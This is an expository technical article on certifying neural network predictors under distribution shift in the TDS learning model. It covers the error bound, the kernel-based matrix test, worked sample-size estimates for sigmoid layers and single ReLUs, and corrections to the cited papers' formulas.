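# Certifying neural networks under distribution shift with testable learning guarantees

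## What a certificate under distribution shift promises

Machine-learning systems infer a rule from labelled examples. The standard theory of why the rule works on new cases assumes that those cases come from the same probability distribution as the examples. Often the distribution of the examples, called the training distribution, differs from that of the new cases, called the test distribution. This mismatch is called distribution shift. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) cites medical studies in which models for detecting skin cancer or pneumonia failed to generalise, often for this reason.

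*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient algorithms that certify neural networks under distribution shift. The paper's conference slides use the example of a predictor of collision risk for self-driving cars that is trained in a big city and deployed in the suburbs. Suppose the developer has many city scenes, each with a risk score between 0 and 1, and many suburban scenes with no scores. Without suburban scores, the developer cannot measure the predictor's error in the suburbs. Good accuracy in the city does not guarantee good accuracy there, since suburban roads may be full of situations that are rare in the city data.

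Testable learning with distribution shift, or TDS learning, is a formal model of this predicament. The learner is an algorithm that takes the labelled city scenes and the unlabelled suburban ones. It then either accepts, returning a predictor with a guarantee on its suburban error, or rejects the suburban data as a whole. (In the related PQ model, which Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, compare with TDS learning, the learner refuses individual inputs instead.)

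Klivans and colleagues first posted their paper introducing the model in November 2023. Earlier theory bounded the test error by the training error plus a measure of distance between the training and test distributions. Every known algorithm for computing these distances took exponential time, even for halfspaces, which classify inputs by which side of a hyperplane they fall on. Directly checking that the training and test inputs come from the same distribution is no easier, because it can take a number of samples exponential in the number of input coordinates. An algorithm can avoid these problems by checking only the statistics of the inputs that could matter to the functions under consideration.

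The 2023 work used this idea to give algorithms for halfspaces, intersections of halfspaces, decision trees and small logical formulas. The algorithms need training inputs from a well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian, but assume nothing about the test inputs. These are all yes-or-no classifiers, so the results did not cover networks that output a number, such as a risk score. The work also proved that learning with a certificate can be far harder than ordinary learning. For convex sets under Gaussian inputs in d dimensions, ordinary learners run in time roughly 2 to the power √d, while any TDS learner needs a number of samples exponential in d.

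### The definition for numerical predictions

For a predictor h, let train(h) be its root-mean-square error on the training distribution: take the gap between the true label y and the prediction h(x), square it, average over the distribution, and take the square root. In symbols, train(h) = √E[(y − h(x))²]. Let test(h) be the same quantity on the test distribution. Now fix a class of functions, for instance all networks of a given shape. Two numbers describe how well the class suits the problem:

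opt = the smallest value of train(f) over all f in the class

λ = the smallest value of train(f) + test(f) over all f in the class

λ is called the joint error because its minimum is taken over single functions, so the same f must do well on both distributions. The function that achieves λ need not be the one that achieves opt.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues then ask two things of the learner, each with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the samples, where δ is a small failure probability chosen in advance. The first is soundness: if the learner accepts, its predictor h satisfies

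test(h) ≤ opt + λ + ε

where ε, the excess error, is also chosen in advance. The other is completeness: if the training and test marginals are equal, the learner accepts. A marginal is the distribution of the inputs alone, without their labels.

Suppose the best network for the city has an error of 0.10 there, so opt = 0.10. Suppose also that the smallest sum of city and suburban errors for any network is 0.15, reached by a network with an error of 0.10 in the city and 0.05 in the suburbs, so λ = 0.15. With ε = 0.05, a learner that accepts guarantees a suburban error of at most 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.30, which is six times that network's suburban error. The bound is loose partly because no network in the class has a training error below opt, so λ is at least opt and the bound is at least 2·opt + ε.

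It helps to see where the three terms come from. Let f* be the function that achieves λ, and measure the distance between two predictors by the root-mean-square gap between their outputs. The argument is a chain of inequalities:

1. test(h) is at most test(f*) plus the distance between h and f* on test inputs.
2. The distance between h and f* on test inputs is at most their distance on training inputs, plus a little.
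3. Their distance on training inputs is at most train(h) + train(f*).
4. train(h) is at most opt, plus a little.

Adding the steps gives test(f*) + train(f*) + opt + ε, which is λ + opt + ε. Steps 1 and 3 are the triangle inequality, and step 4 is ordinary learning on labelled data. Only step 2 relates the two distributions, and it involves no labels, so unlabelled samples are enough to check it. Because f* is unknown, the learner must check step 2 for every function that f* could be. This gets harder as the class gets more complicated, which is why networks with few layers and small weights come first.

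If there is no shift, the training and test data have the same joint distribution of inputs and labels. Then train(f) = test(f) for every f, λ becomes 2·opt, and the bound becomes 3·opt + ε. With the numbers above, this is 0.35. A learner in the classical setting, with one distribution and arbitrary labels, aims for opt + ε, or 0.15. (The bound was lower with the shift, 0.30, only because the suburbs in the example are easier than the city.) In *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Stavropoulos (2026) treats the factor of 3 as a defect of the definition and repairs it for yes-or-no classifiers. The new definition requires the learner to return an h such that, for every f in the class, the share of test inputs on which h and f disagree is at most train(f) + ε. Taking f = f* gives a test error of at most λ + ε, without the separate opt term. The bound still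 includes λ, and the predictor may have to make random choices.

The certified error is an average, so acceptance gives no assurance about any particular scene. If labels and predictions lie between 0 and 1, a predictor that is off by 0.30 on every suburban scene has a root-mean-square error of 0.30. So does a predictor that is perfect on 91 of every 100 scenes and off by 1 on the other 9, since √0.09 = 0.30. The guarantee also applies only to the distribution that supplied the unlabelled samples, so it does not cover later changes in the suburbs.

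Soundness means that the probability that the learner accepts and its predictor breaks the bound is at most δ. The probability that a predictor breaks the bound, given that the learner accepted, can be higher. If the learner nearly always rejects on some test distribution, the predictors it does accept could all break the bound, and soundness would still hold.

Completeness is required because a learner that always rejected would be sound but useless. The requirement is weak, since the learner may reject even if the suburbs differ from the city only in some harmless way, such as the colour of the road signs. A rejection is evidence that the inputs differ rather than that the predictor is bad. Sampling leaves some room for tiny shifts. Call two input distributions p-close if no event's probabilities under them differ by more than p. A batch of m samples can then reveal the difference with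 probability at most m·p, so a learner that draws 1,000 suburban scenes must accept almost as often at p = 1/100,000 as at p = 0. Guaranteeing acceptance under larger shifts requires a stronger definition, tolerant TDS learning, in which the learner must also accept when the input distributions are merely close. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) achieves this for several classes of yes-or-no functions.

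### Why nobody can read off the bound

The 0.30 in the example depended on knowing that λ was 0.15. The developer does not know this, and the learner does not either.

Klivans and colleagues (2024) prove that, if a class contains the opposite of each of its functions, no TDS learner for it can have an error guarantee substantially better than λ + ε. Their proof compares two situations, again with yes-or-no labels. In both, the training and test inputs have the same distribution, and some function f in the class labels the training data perfectly. In the first, f also labels the test data perfectly, so λ = 0. In the second, every test label is the opposite of what f gives, so any classifier is wrong about each input in either training or test, but not both, and λ = 1. The learner never sees test labels, so it can't distinguish the two situations. Completeness requires it to accept in both,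 and a classifier with 2% test error in one has 98% test error in the other. The construction is contrived, as they acknowledge, but milder versions are easy to imagine. For example, suburban scenes might look like city scenes to the camera but have roads that freeze more often.

λ can be large even when the labelling rule does not change, because the class may contain no function that fits both distributions well. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) reviews impossibility theorems about learners that have no test labels and cannot reject. In one theorem, the same rule labels both distributions and the inputs are close, but λ is not small, and the learner's error exceeds one half with high probability. Another theorem shows that a small λ and a common labelling rule are not sufficient unless the inputs are also comparable, which is the condition a TDS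 learner tests.

The developer can estimate the training error of h from held-out city scenes, and by the chain above, test(h) is at most train(h) + λ plus a small amount. We know that λ is at least opt, but we have no useful upper bound on it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) split λ into the training error and the test error of the joint optimum f*, and the developer can measure neither here. Estimating the test error takes test labels. The training error would be easy to estimate if f* were known, but identifying f* also takes test labels. A modest sample of scored suburban scenes would help, but the developer could then estimate test(h) directly and would have much less need of a certificate.

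Acceptance therefore certifies a relation between the test error and λ, not a numerical value for the error. This is still useful because it replaces the question of how a complicated predictor behaves on unfamiliar inputs with the question of whether any single network in the class could do well on both the training and test distributions. An engineer may have reason to think one could, for instance because braking distances obey the same physics everywhere.

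When labels are numbers, some assumption about how large the test labels can be is unavoidable. Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025) show this with a training distribution whose only input and only label are zero. The test distribution is the same, except that with a tiny probability it produces an enormous input whose label is either zero or enormous. In either case, a linear function fits both distributions perfectly, so opt and λ are zero. The learner will almost surely never see the rare input, and even if it did, it could not tell which label is correct. More samples do not remove the possible error, because it grows as the probability of the rare input shrinks. The algorithms therefore assume that all labels lie between −M and M for a known M, or at least that some moment of the labels higher than the second is bounded. Risk scores between 0 and 1 meet this condition.

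### The networks, and three tools

The networks in question are layered functions of an input x with d coordinates. A network has weight matrices A₁, …, Aₜ and an activation function σ, which acts on each coordinate separately. It computes

f₁(x) = A₁x, and then fᵢ(x) = Aᵢσ(fᵢ₋₁(x)) for i = 2, …, t

and its output is the single number fₜ(x). The depth t counts weight matrices, so a network with one hidden layer has depth 2. The first-layer width k is the number of neurons in the first hidden layer, that is, the number of rows of A₁. Each of these rows has Euclidean length at most 1. The weight bound W limits the sum of the absolute values of all weights after the first layer. If a depth-2 network has four hidden neurons with output weights 0.5, −0.5, 0.75 and 0.25, then k = 4 and W = 2 will do. Finally, R is the radius of a ball around the origin that contains the inputs, or the part of them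 that matters.

A function is L-Lipschitz if its output changes by at most L times the change in its input. The absolute value |x| is 1-Lipschitz, but a step from 0 to 1 is not Lipschitz for any L, because an arbitrarily small change in input across the threshold changes the output by 1. The algorithms for networks require an L-Lipschitz activation. Chandrasekaran and colleagues show, by following a small change of input through the layers, that the whole network is then Lipschitz with a constant of at most √k·(WL)ᵗ⁻¹. For the network just described, with L = 1, this bound is 4, so moving the input by 0.01 moves the predicted risk by at most 0.04. With the same k and W but a depth of 5, the bound is 32. It grows exponentially with depth whenever WL is greater than 1.

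Lipschitz functions matter here because polynomials can approximate them, and polynomials are much easier to fit and to test. A uniform approximation is a polynomial that stays within ε of the function at every point of the ball of radius R. For example, x² + 1/8 stays within 1/8 of |x| on the interval from −1 to 1. Outside the interval this bound no longer holds, and at x = 3 the polynomial gives 9.125 where the function gives 3. Because a uniform approximation is accurate at every point in the ball, it holds for inputs there whatever distribution they come from. An approximation that was good only on average over city scenes could be terrible on suburban scenes. Higher accuracy generally takes a polynomial of higher degree, and the degree largely determines the running time.

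Polynomials in many variables have a practical drawback, which is their size. Fitting one of degree 5 in 100 variables by the direct route means expanding each input into a list of all products of up to five coordinates, about ten billion entries if one counts the same factors in a different order separately. A kernel avoids writing the list out. It is a function K(x, z) that returns the inner product of the two expanded lists while working only with the short originals. In this case

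K(x, z) = 1 + (x·z) + (x·z)² + … + (x·z)⁵

where x·z is the ordinary inner product of the inputs, so that a hundred multiplications and a few powers replace ten billion products. Kernel methods fit a function using only such values, one for each pair of data points, and the amount of computation then depends on the number of data points instead of the length of the list.

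## Certifying networks with one hidden layer of sigmoids

The sigmoid function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at u = 0. A network with one hidden layer of k sigmoids computes

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + aₖσ(wₖ·x)

As before, the vectors w₁, …, wₖ have length at most 1, and W bounds the sum of the absolute values of a₁, …, aₖ. Chandrasekaran and colleagues certify this class in polynomial time when the training inputs come from a ball of fixed radius and are well behaved in a sense explained below.

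They can do so because polynomials approximate the sigmoid closely. Between −1 and 1, the line 1/2 + u/4 stays within 0.02 of σ(u). Subtracting u³/48 brings the error below 0.002, and adding u⁵/480 brings it below 0.0002. Raising the degree by two divides the error by about ten, so the degree needed for error ε grows only in proportion to log(1/ε). For the ReLU, max(0, u), which has a corner at zero, the degree grows in proportion to 1/ε. If x lies in the unit ball, every w·x lies between −1 and 1, so replacing σ with the cubic changes the network's output by at most 0.002·W. A network with W = 2 is therefore within 0.004 of a cubic polynomial in x.

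The number of samples depends on two more quantities, A and B. Let ψ(x) be the list of all products of up to ℓ coordinates of x, so that the kernel K(x, z) is the inner product of ψ(x) and ψ(z). Any polynomial of degree ℓ is the inner product of ψ(x) with some coefficient vector v. B is an upper bound on the squared length of v, and A is the largest value in the ball of K(x, x), the squared length of ψ(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the polynomial has absolute value at most √(AB) on the ball.

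Goel, Kanade and colleagues (2016), in *Reliably Learning the ReLU in Polynomial Time*, show why B can stay small even when x has thousands of coordinates. Suppose a polynomial β₀ + β₁u + β₂u² + … approximates σ(u), and substitute u = w·x. The coefficient of the product x₁x₂, for instance, becomes β₂w₁w₂. Squaring all the coefficients and adding them up gives

β₀² + β₁²|w|² + β₂²|w|⁴ + …

which is at most β₀² + β₁² + β₂² + … because |w| ≤ 1. The number of coordinates has dropped out. For the cubic above, the sum is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/2304, or about 0.31. Combining neurons multiplies the length of v by at most W and its square by at most W², so B = 1.25 is enough for W = 2. On the unit ball, A = 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4.

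### The algorithm

The learner takes as input the radius R of the ball, the label bound M, A and B, the accuracy ε of the polynomial approximation, the failure probability δ, and two numbers C and ℓ that describe the training distribution. The algorithm certifies an excess error of 5ε rather than ε. It proceeds as follows.

1. Draw m labelled training examples and m unlabelled test inputs. These are the reference samples. Reject if any test input lies outside the ball.
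2. Describe every input x by 2m features, namely its kernel values K(x, z) with each of the 2m reference points z. Call this list φ(x).
3. Fit a predictor p̂(x) = Σ a_z K(z, x), where the sum runs over the training reference points only. Choose the coefficients that minimise the squared error on the labelled examples, subject to Σ a_z a_w K(z, w) ≤ B.
4. Draw N fresh unlabelled inputs from each distribution. These are the verification samples. Reject if any test input lies outside the ball.
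5. Average the 2m-by-2m matrix φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over the training verification sample to get a matrix Φ, and over the test verification sample to get a matrix Φ′.
6. Find the largest value of aᵀΦ′a / aᵀΦa over all vectors a. Reject if it exceeds 1 + ε²/(50AB).
7. Otherwise accept, and output h(x), which is p̂(x) clipped to the range from −M to M.

The fit in step 3 is a convex problem, so every local minimum is global, unlike in training the network itself. The learner outputs a polynomial rather than a network, which the definition of TDS learning allows. In step 6, the learner first checks that every combination of features that vanishes on the training verification sample also vanishes on the test one, and rejects if not. It then multiplies Φ′ on both sides by the inverse square root of Φ and computes the largest eigenvalue of the result. All of this takes time polynomial in m and N, and the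 learner never writes out ψ(x).

### Why the features come from the data

A more obvious test would compare the average of ψ(x)ψ(x)ᵀ under the two distributions. For polynomials of degree 5 in 100 variables, each matrix would have about 10²⁰ entries. The vector φ(x) replaces ψ(x) with a list of kernel values whose length does not depend on the number of variables.

The shorter list must still be able to approximate f*, the unknown network that achieves the joint error λ. The representer theorem, a standard fact about kernels, guarantees that it can. Let v be the coefficient vector of the polynomial that approximates f*. We can write v as a combination of the vectors ψ(z), for the reference points z, plus a remainder perpendicular to all of them. The polynomial's value at z is the inner product of v with ψ(z), so dropping the remainder leaves the value at every reference point unchanged, and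 it cannot lengthen v. The resulting polynomial, p*, has the form Σ a_z K(z, x), which is a combination of the 2m features.

This argument also explains why the reference points include test inputs. With training points alone, dropping the remainder would preserve the polynomial's values on the training reference sample but could change them on test inputs, where p* might then be far from f*. The fit in step 3 can use training points alone because it needs to do well only on the labelled examples. Its output p̂ is also a combination of the same 2m features, with the coefficients of the test points equal to zero.

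The difference between p̂ and p* is then also a combination of the features, with some coefficient vector a. Its mean square on a verification sample is aᵀΦa or aᵀΦ′a, depending on the sample. Since p* is unknown, the learner uses the eigenvalue computation to check every direction a at once.

### Why the comparison is a ratio

Suppose there are two invented features. The first is 1 if the road bends right and −1 if it bends left, each half the time. The second is 1 if there is a horse on the road and 0 otherwise. Horses appear in 1% of the city scenes used for training and 2% of the suburban scenes used for testing, equally often on left and right bends. The training matrix is diag(1, 0.01), which has these numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the test matrix is diag(1, 0.02). The ratio of test to training values is 1 in the first direction and 2 in the second, so the learner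 rejects.

The doubling matters because the fit may be poor on scenes with horses. Suppose p̂ and p* differ by 1 on scenes with a horse and agree on all others. Their root-mean-square distance is √0.01 = 0.10 in the city and √0.02 ≈ 0.14 in the suburbs.

The two matrices differ by 0.01 in a single entry, so a test on the size of the difference might pass. If horses appeared in 1 of every 10,000 city scenes and 1 of every 100 suburban ones, the entries would again differ by about 0.01. But if p̂ and p* differed by 10 on scenes with horses, they would be 0.1 apart in the city and 1 apart in the suburbs. A small difference between the matrices is harmless only if the coefficients a_z are small, and the algorithm does not bound their size. Its constraint limits Σ a_z a_w K(z, w), the squared length of the polynomial's coefficient vector. When two reference points nearly coincide, their a_z can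 be enormous with opposite signs while the polynomial stays small. A bound on the ratio works for coefficients of any size.

The test can also reject when a feature becomes less common. With only the two features above, a drop in the number of horses would pass. But the kernel includes a constant term, so combinations of the real features can usually reproduce a constant or come close to one. If there were no horses in the suburbs, the function "1 minus the horse feature" would have a mean square of 1 there and 0.99 in the city. The ratio is about 1.01, and the learner would reject, since the threshold is, for example, 1.000002 when A = B = 10 and ε = 0.1. A predictor that has learned about horses would not be harmed by their absence, so this is one of the needless rejections that the definition permits.

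### From acceptance to a bound on the error

Suppose that the learner accepts. The proof fills in the chain of inequalities from the previous section to bound the distance between h and f* on the test distribution by their distance on the labelled training examples, which the learner can control. The chain goes from one sample to the next, and each step adds a small amount to the bound.

| Move | Reason | Added error |
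|---|---|---|
| From the test distribution to the test reference sample | averages over large samples are accurate | 0.1ε |
| From f* to p* on that sample | polynomial approximation and the representer theorem | 1.5ε |
| From the test reference sample to the test verification sample | accurate averages | 0.2ε |
| From the test verification sample to the training verification sample | the matrix test | 0.3ε |
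| From the training verification sample to the training reference sample | accurate averages | 0.2ε |
| From the distance between p̂ and p* to the error of p̂ plus the error of f* | triangle inequality, with p* again standing in for f* | 1.5ε |
| From the error of p̂ on that sample to opt | the fit does at least as well as the polynomial that approximates the best training network | 1.1ε |
| From the error of f* on that sample to train(f*) | accurate averages | 0.1ε |

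The additions come to exactly 5ε, so

test(h) ≤ test(f*) + train(f*) + opt + 5ε = opt + λ + 5ε

Polynomial approximation accounts for 4ε of the 5ε, sampling for 0.7ε, and the matrix test for the remaining 0.3ε. The matrix test is the only step that compares the two distributions.

That last figure explains the threshold. Write ρ for ε²/(50AB), and let D be the distance between p̂ and p* on the training verification sample. Acceptance means their squared distance on the test verification sample is at most (1 + ρ)D², so their distance there is at most D + √ρ·D. Neither polynomial exceeds √(AB), so D is at most 2√(AB). The extra term √ρ·D is then at most 2√(AB)·√ρ = 2ε/√50, or about 0.28ε.

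Clipping matters because the test distribution is arbitrary. The test inputs in the learner's sample all lay inside the ball, but inputs too rare to appear in a sample may lie far outside it, where a polynomial can take huge values. A few such values could make the average error large. Every label lies between −M and M, so clipping a prediction to that range never increases its error and keeps the error to at most 2M. Even within the ball, the only general limit on p̂ is √(AB), which is 10 when A = B = 10. Goel and colleagues clip their predictor to keep its predictions in a smaller range, because the sample sizes in their proof depend on how large and how steep the loss can become over that range.

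The bound assumes, among other things, that every test label lies within M of zero, which unlabelled data cannot confirm. It also assumes that the chosen kernel, with the chosen B, approximates every network in the class. This can be proved mathematically, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues do so for sigmoid networks.

### Why the learner accepts when nothing has shifted

The error bound would still hold if the test were too strict, but the learner would lose completeness. When the city and the suburbs supply inputs from the same distribution, Φ and Φ′ are two estimates of one matrix, and the learner accepts only if they agree closely in every direction. The fresh samples in step 4 and an assumption about the training distribution together make close agreement likely.

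If the learner reused the reference samples for the comparison, it would reject almost regardless of the data. There are 2m features but only m training reference points, so if the features are linearly independent, some combination of them is zero at every training reference point but nonzero at some test reference point. The ratio in that direction is infinite, even if the distribution has not shifted. Because the reference points define the features, a valid comparison requires inputs drawn afterwards.

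Fresh samples are not enough if some function of the inputs is almost always zero and occasionally large. Suppose a certain kind of vehicle appears in one in a million scenes in both the city and the suburbs, and each verification sample has a million scenes. The vehicle then has a 23% chance of appearing in the suburban sample but not in the city one. If this happens and some combination of the features is nonzero only in scenes with that vehicle, the ratio is again infinite and the learner rejects.

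Hypercontractivity limits such behaviour. A distribution is hypercontractive with constant C if every polynomial p of degree ℓ satisfies

E[p(x)²ᵗ] ≤ (Ct)²ˡᵗ · (E[p(x)²])ᵗ for every whole number t

where the l in the exponent is the degree ℓ. For t = 2, this means that the fourth moment of p is at most (2C) to the power 4ℓ times the square of its second moment. The horse feature has a second moment and a fourth moment of 0.01 in the city, so its fourth moment is 100 times the square of its second. For the one-in-a-million vehicle the factor is a million. The rarer the feature, the larger C has to be, and the verification sample grows as a power of C. As Chandrasekaran and colleagues note, the uniform distribution on the corners of a cube is hypercontractive for some constant C, and so are log-concave distributions, which include the uniform distribution on any convex body. Traffic scenes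 are full of rare objects, so a realistic C might be large.

None of the moves in the table uses hypercontractivity. If a developer wrongly assumes it, they will see needless rejections, but the guarantee on accepted predictors still holds. This is convenient because an event too rare to appear in a sample can break hypercontractivity, so the developer can't verify it directly from the data.

### Polynomial time and enormous samples

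For any class that a kernel can represent in this way, the running time is polynomial in d, 1/ε, A, B, M, 2ˡ, Cˡ and (log(1/δ))ˡ, where l is the degree. For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoids and a fixed radius, l is proportional to log(W/ε), and the bounds on A and B are at most exponential in l, apart from factors that are powers of W. An exponential of a logarithm is a power (2 to the power log₂(1/ε) is 1/ε), so the running time is polynomial in W/ε.

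The precise result has these conditions:

- the training inputs lie in a ball whose radius is a constant, and their distribution is hypercontractive with a constant C;
- the rows of the first weight matrix have length at most a constant, and the remaining weights have absolute values that sum to at most W;
- all training and test labels lie between −M and M;
- the failure probability is 0.1.

Under these conditions, the time and the number of samples are polynomial in d, 1/ε, W and M. The first-layer width k does not appear, because W already limits the combined effect of the neurons. The conditions fix the failure probability δ because of the factor (log(1/δ))ˡ. If δ and ε both shrink, the factor's base and exponent both grow, so it outgrows every polynomial in 1/ε and log(1/δ).

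The algorithm sets the sample sizes to

m = c · (ABM)⁴/ε⁴ · log(1/δ)

N = c · m² · ABC/ε⁴ · (4C·log(4/δ))⁴ˡ⁺¹

where c is a large constant that the paper leaves unspecified. With A = B = 10, M = 1 and ε = 0.1, the fraction in m is 100⁴/0.1⁴ = 10¹². The developer would need on the order of a trillion city scenes, each with a risk score, before counting c. In return, the certified excess error would be 5ε = 0.5. For scores between 0 and 1 this is worthless, since a predictor that always answers 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5. A more useful excess error of 0.05 requires ε = 0.01, which multiplies m by 10,000 even if A and B stay the same.

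The verification samples need no labels, but they are far larger. On the unit ball, A = 10 corresponds to degree 9, so the last factor in N has an exponent of 37. With ε = 0.1, C = 1 and δ = 0.1, N exceeds 10⁷³, which is far too many samples to collect. The printed formula for N is also too small. Substituting the threshold of the matrix test into the paper's lemma on sampling error gives (AB)² where the formula has AB, which makes N another 100 times larger. The correction doesn't affect the claim of polynomial time.

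These values of A and B are not unusually bad. Even for the network with W = 2 and its cubic approximation, where AB is only 5, an excess error of 0.05 requires m of about 1.4 × 10¹¹ and N of about 10⁴⁶, again with c and C set to 1.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that these sizes are sufficient, not that they are necessary, and the proof is loose in several places. For the threshold, the argument above replaced √(1 + ρ) with 1 + √ρ, but √(1 + ρ) is also at most 1 + ρ/2, a much tighter bound when ρ is tiny. With this bound, a tolerance of ρ = 0.3ε/√(AB) fits the same error budget. For A = B = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is 0.003 instead of 0.000002. An average over N inputs typically has a relative error of around 1/√N, so even with a single feature, a tolerance of 0.000002 takes hundreds of billions of verification scenes, however good the analysis. A tolerance of 0.003 takes about a hundred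 thousand.

The factor m² in N is also loose. The proof shows that Φ is accurate in every direction by summing the squared errors of all its entries, and this sum can be far larger than the error in the worst direction.

At these sizes, the kernel can even be a disadvantage. For the small network, φ(x) has 2m features, or about 290 billion. Inputs with 100 coordinates have only 176,851 distinct products of up to three coordinates, so writing out the polynomial features directly would take much less computation. The kernel's list is shorter only above about 12,000 coordinates, which an ordinary photograph exceeds. The kernel's main advantage is that m does not depend on d, while the number of direct features is d raised to a power that grows with log(1/ε), which is not polynomial.

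A developer could run the same steps on a few thousand scenes, but the test would be unlikely to accept at the printed threshold, and acceptance would not come with a proved bound. The paper reports no experiments, so there is no evidence on how often the test accepts with realistic sample sizes.

### The same networks without shift

Goel and colleagues had already learned this class in the classical setting of a single distribution. Their networks have k sigmoids and weight vectors of length at most 1 in both layers, which makes W at most √k. The inputs can have any distribution on the unit sphere, and the labels can take any values between −√k and √k. Their algorithm runs in time polynomial in d, k, 1/ε and log(1/δ). As in step 3, it replaces the sigmoids with polynomials, then uses a kernel to search over polynomials with short coefficient vectors.

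They did not need hypercontractivity, because their guarantee requires only that the average error of every polynomial in the search can be estimated from a sample. Bounded kernel values and coefficient vectors are enough for that. A rare vehicle that appears with probability one in a million adds almost nothing to the average error when predictions and labels are bounded. It becomes a problem only when the learner compares ratios. This particular test therefore needs hypercontractivity, but the proof doesn't establish that every possible test does.

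The numbers of labelled examples are harder to compare, because Goel and colleagues state their bounds for the average loss rather than its square root. If opt is 0, a root-mean-square error of 0.1 is a mean squared error of 0.01. For fitting polynomials with AB = 100, labels between −1 and 1 and δ = 0.1, their formula then gives about 6 × 10¹¹ examples. Much of this comes from a factor of 1/ε that they carry over from a harder problem, in which the learner must also avoid false positives. Without that factor, the same calculation gives about 10⁹. So the proved bounds for these methods are large even for ordinary learning, and the shift accounts for only part of the trillion labelled scenes. The earlier algorithm has no counterpart to the verification samples, which far outnumber the labelled examples.

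## Certifying a single ReLU neuron

A ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, computes max(0, w·x), which is w·x when that is positive and 0 otherwise. A single ReLU is harder to certify with the algorithm described above than a whole layer of sigmoids. Chandrasekaran and colleagues run the same steps under the same conditions, with a weight vector w of length 1. Because the ReLU has a corner at zero, the running time they prove is exponential in 1/ε, whereas for the sigmoid layer it was only a power of 1/ε.

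### The price of a corner

Since max(0, u) = (u + |u|)/2 and u/2 is itself a polynomial, approximating the ReLU by a polynomial to within ε is equivalent to approximating |u| to within 2ε.

The polynomial u² + 1/8 from the first section stays within 1/8 of |u| between −1 and 1. The error |u| − u² − 1/8 alternates between its extremes, −1/8 and +1/8, at the five points u = −1, −1/2, 0, 1/2 and 1. *Barycentric-Remez Algorithms for Best Polynomial Approximation in the Chebfun System* (Pachón and Trefethen, 2008) restates a theorem that Borel proved in 1905, which says that a polynomial of degree at most n is the best approximation exactly when its error alternates in this way at n + 2 or more points. Five points are enough for n = 3, so no quadratic or cubic improves on u² + 1/8. The matching polynomial for the ReLU is u²/2 + u/2 + 1/16, with a maximum error of 1/16.

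Raising the degree reduces the error slowly. Bernstein showed in 1914 that the smallest possible error for |u|, multiplied by the degree, approaches a constant as the degree grows through even values, and he placed that constant between 0.278 and 0.286. Varga and Carpenter, in *On the Bernstein Conjecture*, later estimated it to about 50 decimal places, starting with 0.2801. The error for the ReLU is half as large, or about 0.14/ℓ at degree ℓ, so an error of ε requires a degree of about 0.14/ε.

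| Approximation error ε | Certified excess error 5ε | Degree for the ReLU | Degree for the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | about 140 | 3 |

These are the degrees of the best polynomial approximations between −1 and 1. At ε = 0.1 the two functions need nearly the same degree, but the excess error is then 0.5, which is too large to be useful for scores between 0 and 1. At useful accuracies, the degrees differ widely.

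Roughly speaking, a polynomial of degree ℓ that stays moderate in size can't turn sharply in the middle of the interval over a distance much shorter than 1/ℓ, so it rounds off the corner of |u| and misses the tip by an amount of order 1/ℓ. The rest of the function has little effect on the error. For example, Pachón and Trefethen computed the best degree-100 polynomial approximation to e^|u|, which has the same corner at zero and is smooth elsewhere. The error is 0.0028, almost exactly Bernstein's constant divided by 100.

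Replacing the ReLU with a smooth function that stays within ε of it does not avoid the problem. A polynomial within ε of the smooth function would be within 2ε of the ReLU, so by Bernstein's result it would still need degree of order 1/ε.

### From the degree to the running time

The degree ℓ affects the running time mainly through factors exponential in ℓ. One such factor comes from B, the bound on the squared length of the polynomial's coefficient vector. If a polynomial in one variable has degree ℓ and stays between −1 and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1, its squared coefficients add up to at most 2^(Cℓ) for some constant C. Chandrasekaran and colleagues take this fact from Goel and colleagues. As with the sigmoid, substituting u = w·x does not increase the sum when w has length at most 1.

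A polynomial can have small values and still have huge coefficients. The Chebyshev polynomial of degree 14 stays between −1 and 1 on the interval [−1, 1], yet one of its coefficients is 39,424. The large terms cancel, which lets a polynomial bend sharply.

The other quantities behave similarly. A is at most a constant to the power ℓ on a ball of fixed radius, and the factors Cˡ, 2ˡ and (log(1/δ))ˡ have the same form once C and δ are constants. Since ℓ is of order 1/ε, everything that depends on ε fits into one exponential:

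time = poly(d, M) · 2^O(1/ε)

where poly(d, M) is some polynomial in the number of coordinates and the label bound. The result assumes a fixed radius for the ball and a failure probability of 0.1.

The printed formula for the number of verification samples contains the factor (4C·log(4/δ))⁴ˡ⁺¹. With C = 1 and δ = 0.1, this factor is about 10¹⁵ for a cubic and about 10⁶⁶ for a polynomial of degree 14. Nobody could collect that many samples in either case. For a single ReLU with a certified excess error of 0.05, even the proved bound is out of reach by a further fifty orders of magnitude.

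Halving ε doubles the degree, which squares the exponential factor. A factor of 1,000 at some error would grow to a million at half that error and a trillion at a quarter of it. With the sigmoid layer, halving ε only multiplies the bound by a constant.

The degree is proportional to R/ε, so doubling the radius R raises it as much as halving the error ε. Rescaling the inputs doesn't avoid this. Dividing them by 10 puts a ball of radius 10 inside the unit ball, but the neuron then needs a weight vector 10 times as long to compute the same function. This is a real restriction for photographs, because if each pixel has a value between 0 and 1, the length of the input vector can grow as the square root of the number of pixels.

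### When the time is polynomial in the dimension

For any fixed ε, the factor 2^O(1/ε) is a constant and the time is polynomial in d. If ε shrinks as d grows, the time stays polynomial only if ε does not shrink too fast. Write the exponential factor as 2^(a/ε) for some constant a. It is at most dᵇ exactly when a/ε ≤ b·log₂ d, which means

ε ≥ (a/b) / log₂ d

So ε has to be at least of order 1/log d. Chandrasekaran and colleagues print the condition as ε < 1/log d in their introduction and again after the formal result. This is a slip, because ε = 1/d satisfies the printed condition but makes the bound 2^O(d). Goel and colleagues, whose 2016 result on ordinary learning has the same running time, state the condition correctly.

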